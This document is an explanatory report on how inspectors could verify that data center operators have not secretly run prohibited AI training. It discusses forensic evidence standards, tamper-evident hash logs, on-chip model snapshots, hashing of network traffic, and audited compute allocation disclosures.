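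Hashing 3.7 TB of accelerator readings at 1 GB per second would take about an hour. One machine working at that speed would be too slow to hash an entire 8 PB storage system, but the job would take about eight and a half hours if 260 drives were read in parallel, each at 1 GB per second.

Where possible, different people should handle different records during the comparison. The Forensic Science Regulator advises giving experts only the information they need for their task. A specialist looking for a training rhythm in power data needs to know how the meter works and what the operator says was running, but not that an employee has accused the operator. A second specialist should repeat the analysis without knowing the first one's conclusion.

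Interviews come after this comparison, and some questions will be about what the records mean. For instance, an account name that looks suspicious may belong to a routine maintenance program. Baker and colleagues write that the people likely to know about undeclared use include the staff who manage the cluster, the engineers who did the work, and the officials who ordered it.

The inspector asks the operator for an explanation last, but still before reaching a finding, because the inspector needs the reply to test the evidence fairly. If the operator gives no explanation, the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for similar situations in criminal cases is to work out a reasonable alternative from the available information, say clearly that the accused did not provide it, and offer to repeat the evaluation if the accused later gives an explanation. In the example, "the operator ran a secret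 simulation" would be a more useful alternative than "no training took place", because the second could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Checking records that the operator wants to keep secret

An honest operator may refuse access to protect its secrets. Daley warns that better AI analysis may worsen the tradeoff between transparency and security, because it helps an inspector infer both secrets and violations from the same data.

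An operator's refusal to give access to its job records may therefore be only weak evidence that it is hiding a run. As an invented example, if 70% of operators hiding a run would refuse, and so would 40% of honest military operators, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.75. Refusal would be stronger evidence if the operator also rejected ways of checking the records without exposing its secrets.

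*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes one possible method, designed for states that are reluctant to reveal all their military sites at once. The state commits to a complete declaration at the start but reveals the sensitive details in stages, and inspectors check each part as negotiations progress.

A data center operator could commit to its job records in a similar way and open only the entries that the inspector selects. Suppose it submits a sealed summary for each of the 60 days, and 20 of them are false. If the inspector opens eight at random, the chance that at least one is false is about 97%. The inspector would still have to compare the opened summaries with other evidence to recognize a false one. The operator would also have to make the commitment before learning of the inspection.

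An inspection can also reveal information gradually. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with automated tests that give only a yes-or-no answer about compliance. If the result is ambiguous, the two sides could allow more detailed output, then let more of the operator's own employees examine the declarations. Outsiders would inspect the operator's code directly only after that. Even a small amount of detailed output can be risky, because a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm or some of the training data.

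### Wording a finding and deciding what to do

A careful report would give separate conclusions about how much computing took place, what it was for and who was responsible. In the example, the evidence might strongly support two months of heavy use, only moderately support training, and leave open whether the operator or a customer was responsible. A single statement that the operator "carried out a prohibited run" would make the weaker conclusions look as well supported as the strongest.

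The Forensic Science Regulator separates questions about where material came from, what someone did and whether it was a crime, and leaves the decision on guilt to the court. Similarly, an inspector could report that a site used 18.8 million more chip-hours than its operator declared, and leave the agreement's governing body to decide whether this was a violation. The inspector should also write "we found no checkpoints" rather than "there were no checkpoints", since the search may have missed some.

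The Forensic Science Regulator advises that a measurement shows someone exceeded a legal limit only if its whole range of uncertainty lies above that limit. If the undeclared 18.8 million chip-hours were training, and utilization was between 30% and 50%, they would amount to between 2.0 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would show that the training exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but not a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because part of the range lies below the higher limit.

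How certain the inspector needs to be depends on the next step. A simple rule is to act if the probability of a violation is greater than:

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly failing to act)

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as letting a violation go unpunished, the inspector should be at least 90% sure before accusing an operator. A request for clarification does far less harm to an innocent operator, so a probability of a few percent may be enough to justify one. The 22% probability of training in the earlier example would justify more questions and perhaps a focused investigation, but not an accusation.

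Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal with ambiguous findings, as some arms-control agreements have done. In a focused investigation, inspectors might interview more people, check more machines or recheck a larger share of the declared work. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous results by repeating a nuclear facility's entire inventory, which is slow and expensive. Switching off the example cluster during an investigation would cost about $1.2 million a day. An agreement might therefore require a higher probability of violation for a shutdown than for other steps, or offer compensation if the suspicion proved wrong.

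Repeated small violations are a harder problem, because an operator could keep each one too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could impose partial penalties to discourage this. But an honest operator with unusual equipment or poor records could also produce a series of ambiguous results. Before treating the series as a pattern, an inspector would have to check that the results did not share an innocent cause.

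Governments can't use statistics to decide how much remaining doubt they should accept. In the 1963 dispute over inspections for a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about acceptable uncertainty rather than technical calculations. In the AI agreement he imagines, the two sides would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and its consequences.

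## Which records would have to be required before the inspection?

An agreement could require operators and their suppliers to keep certain records and store them so that later changes can be detected. The simplest rules would cost very little but would mostly preserve records that already exist. More ambitious rules could require records that link a particular accelerator to a particular model, but nobody has a working way to produce them yet.

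### Longer retention and outside copies

Current law protects only some of the useful records, mainly utilities' meter data and companies' financial documents. No general US or EU law appears to require an operator to keep job records, network logs or accelerator readings.

The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and amount of stored data each year, as *Governing Through the Cloud* describes. An annual total can't show when a run stopped, but the operator may have had to submit it before learning of any inspection. The rule exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, which might be the ones an inspector most wants to check.

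Storage costs are a weak argument against keeping more records. In a year, the example cluster would produce about 250 MB of data from two facility power readings a second, about 23 TB from nine readings a second on every accelerator, and about 440 TB of flow records at Cisco's typical rate. The flow records would need 16 large hard disks, which would cost €8,000 at the €500 per disk that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes. A more serious objection is that long-lived logs give thieves and hostile governments more to steal.

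*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed in 2024 that cloud providers keep records for regulators, much as banks and telephone companies do. Providers already collect usage data for billing, so the proposal would mainly require them to organize it, keep it and link it to a verified customer. Regulators could request general usage figures, but the details would stay confidential unless an investigation needed them. The proposal also covers companies that use their own data centers, so a developer could not avoid the record-keeping requirement by calling its usage internal.

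At the time, the US government was planning similar rules under Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The paper recommended extending the rules to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rules. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to identify certain customers and keep records, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

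Any new rule would have to define the computing that operators must count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities can create loopholes. For a run that moved, a good rule would require the second site to report the computing used to produce the checkpoint it started from, as well as its own.

Longer retention also does little against a deliberate cleanup if the operator has the only copy. The rule could require the operator to send an outside party a daily copy, but many operators would refuse to hand over their job records. They might be more willing to deposit something that reveals nothing about the jobs.

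### Logs that show later changes

A tamper-evident log uses hashes, the short strings that change completely if anyone alters the data behind them. It works as follows:

1. The logging software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. For each new entry, it joins the entry to the previous hash and hashes the two together.
3. At regular intervals, the operator sends the latest hash to an outside party, which records when it arrived.
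4. During an inspection, the inspector recalculates the hashes from the operator's log and compares them with the deposited ones.

In symbols, where H is the hash function:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose the operator of the example run deposits a hash with an outside party at the end of each day and later edits a job record from day 20. When the inspector recalculates the hashes from the edited log, they match the deposits through day 19 and differ from day 20 onward. The operator can recalculate its own chain to fit the edited log, but it can't change the hashes the outside party already holds. The inspector therefore learns that somebody changed the log and that the earliest change is in the entries for day 20.

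An operator can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last deposit, so frequent deposits are better. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hourly deposits would total only about 280 KB a year.

To check a simple chain, the inspector has to see every entry. A hash tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one hash remains. The operator deposits that final hash and can later prove that one entry was among a million by revealing only that entry and 20 hashes. Web browsers already use public logs built this way to help catch falsely issued website certificates.

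The inspector could work out a short entry by guessing likely text, such as "idle", and checking whether its hash matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that one specialized chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

The main limitation is that an operator can hash a false entry as easily as a true one. If the operator labels the example run "inference" from the first day, the hashes will all match, but they will show only that the label hasn't changed since then. Hashes also can't reveal a job that nobody logged. If the operator destroys the log, the deposited hashes show that it existed but not what it contained.

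Even so, the operator would have to decide what to claim before it knew when an inspection would come or which outside records the inspector would have.

### Snapshots of the model in a chip's memory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed having the accelerators create some of the records. At random times, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would briefly stop the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory. The operator would keep the copy. The firmware would hash the copy and either store the hash permanently on the chip or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The times have to be random because an operator who knew them could put a harmless model in memory just beforehand.

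An inspector who later found such a hash would ask the operator for the matching copy and a training transcript, which records the data, settings and checkpoints that produced the model. The inspector could then re-run parts of the training on machines that both sides trust and check whether the results are close to the recorded checkpoints.

The inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. For one inspection after a run, Shavit's formula simplifies to:

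s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect and p is the desired probability of catching the run. The probability that a randomly chosen chip has a relevant snapshot is q:

q = share of the chips used in the run × (1 − e^(−ft))

Each chip saves an average of f snapshots a day, and t is the number of days on which a snapshot would count as evidence. Snapshots saved before the run passed the limit don't count, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit.

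Suppose the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the operator owns a million accelerators, of which the example run used 20,000. The run passes the limit about halfway through, which leaves 30 days. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, 95% of the chips in the run would save at least one during that time:

q = 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019

s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.981) ≈ 120

The inspector would therefore have a 90% chance of catching the run by checking about 120 of the million chips. Shavit estimated that a worldwide search for smaller runs, able to find any run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

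Frequent snapshots could slow training, because when one accelerator stops to save, the others have to wait. In the example cluster, an accelerator would save a snapshot every 43 seconds. If each snapshot halted the run for half a second, the operator would lose about 1% of its training time. It would also have to store about 1.9 PB of snapshots. Taking a tenth as many would cut both the lost time and the storage by 90%, but the inspector would have to check about 440 chips instead of 120.

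For this method to work, the chip has to refuse firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, refuse old versions without the logging feature, and protect the secret keys it uses to sign messages. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer not to have left the operator a way to turn off logging. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited physical access to a chip could defeat these protections, so inspectors would have to examine the sampled chips for damage. They would also need a reliable list of who owned which chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

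The firmware also has no simple way to tell training from other work, such as climate modeling, so some chips might have to be exempt. Researchers have not found a way to check transcripts that is both efficient and provably hard to fool. Re-running the same training gives slightly different results because of small hardware variations, so the inspector has to accept an approximate match. Attackers have already beaten an early method of this kind.

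Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random parameters that the inspector could reproduce using an agreed method. This would prevent an operator from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last had ended. In the example, the run at the second site would fail this test because it started from a model that had already trained for 60 days, so the operator would have to produce the transcript from the first site too.

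### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to create records at the cluster's boundary without changing the accelerators. A device on each outside link would hash all the data passing through it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original data. Optical splitters would let each side check what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

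Months later, the inspector could choose some of the hashes and ask the operator to explain them. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 network packets with one token in each, and the model has written answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator would send both answers, and the requests that led to them, to a secure facility. The facility would run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and check that their hash matched the recorded one. The inspector would learn the result without seeing the text.

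An operator with 100,000 accelerators serving users at full speed would need 1,260 PB of storage a year, by the paper's estimate. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate is deliberately high, because each four-byte token is stored in about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing only the text and rebuilding the formatting when needed could save about 98% of the space.

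These records would be especially useful if the run moved over the network, since the operator would have to explain 14 TB of outgoing data that matched no declared work. They would not show a checkpoint that someone carried out of the data center on a drive, so the method also depends on guards or cameras.

If the run paused in place, there might be no unusual transfer to find, and the hashes would mainly help test a claim that the accelerators had been serving users. If the operator claimed that the inference was for internal use, it would have less outside traffic to show, and the inspector would have to look for other evidence of the inference.

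An operator could still send out some information unnoticed, because re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its answers exactly. The paper estimates that the permitted differences could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If all 20,000 accelerators in the example were serving users at 2,000 tokens a second each, they could send out 4 megabits of hidden data per second. At that rate, the 14 TB checkpoint would take almost 11 months to leave, but a finished 2 TB model would take about 46 days. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable could shrink this leak considerably.

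Financial firms already use similar network equipment to meet record-keeping rules. The researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not yet tested the complete design on real hardware.

### Audited accounts of how a company uses its chips

The newest proposal is the verified compute allocation disclosure, a regular report on how a company has used its chips. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published the idea in November 2026 as a step toward slowing AI progress. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any restriction short of switching the chips off would need something like these disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody was monitoring.

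*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would record all its workloads in one database, in chip-hours. Each entry would include the chip type, time and user, plus the model, code or training data, depending on the type of work. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, estimate how many had been idle, and sort the work into categories. It would publish the totals about every two weeks. In one invented example, research to make AI more capable takes 64% of the computing, and serving customers takes 19%.

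An outside auditor would check each report. Lifland divides this into checking that the visible chips did what the company claimed and that there were no hidden ones. The company would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects that it had classified as not improving AI capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the example run accounted for a tenth of the computing in that category, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including it, but the auditor would still have to notice that the description was false.

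Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. They list several ways it could fail:

- Executives could lie in the reports.
- A company could use computing from outside the reported data centers.
- It could classify work that improves AI capabilities as something else, perhaps without any explicit lie.
- Employees could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. In a blog post introducing the proposal, they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

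If the 6% error is a share of a company's total computing, a company with 333,000 accelerators could hide the entire example run within it, because 6% of its chip-hours over 60 days would be about 28.8 million. At a company with only the example's 20,000 accelerators, the same error would be about 1.7 million chip-hours, far too few to hide the run. The method is therefore better suited to limiting the share of computing that goes to research than to ruling out one forbidden run at a very large company.

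The reports also need legal force. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires from leading developers, then moving to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $72 million cost of the example run.

### Comparing the proposals

The ratings below are rough judgments, and the costs leave out guards, inspectors and legal work.

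| Requirement | Cost | Readiness | What outsiders would see | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer retention | Very low | Now | Nothing until an inspection | Records that would otherwise expire |
| Tamper-evident logs | Very low | Weeks to months | Hashes | Evidence of later changes to a log |
| Model snapshots | About 1% of training time, plus storage | Probably years | Hashes and test results | A link between a chip and a particular model |
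| Hashing outside traffic | Storage under 1% of the data center's cost | Perhaps a year | Hashes and test results | A way to check declared inference and outgoing transfers |
| Allocation disclosures | Staff and auditors | Months for a basic version | Public totals, with details for the auditor | A dated account of all the chip-hours |

The proposals differ most in how detailed the records would be. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, to be too coarse to stop secret development. Cankaya, who also worked on the proposal to hash outside traffic, wants records that identify every calculation by a model. The inspector would hold only signed hashes of these records and check random samples. Such records would support more kinds of rules, such as a ban on using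 a model for certain purposes. But if an agreement limits only the size of training runs, reliable totals would provide much of the evidence an inspector needs.

More detailed records also produce more ambiguous results. Cankaya notes that a hash might fail to match because of a cheating operator, a cosmic ray or a software bug. The two sides would have to test the system beforehand to learn how often mismatches occur with honest operators, and agree on how to investigate them.

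Operators will also object to the cost. Cankaya thinks a system would have to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. He also warns that very strict verification can make governments less likely to comply.

Governments may also have little time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a set of measures including network taps and re-running models' outputs might take around a year to put in place. David (in Somerville) argues that preparing such tools in advance would make a treaty less costly, because they would let data centers switch back on after a shutdown.

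An agreement could require longer retention and daily hash deposits from the day it was signed, since neither depends on new devices. It could also require a deposit covering all the records that operators still had. If the operator is a state, the hashes should go to another government or an international body, because the state could order a domestic company to change its copy.
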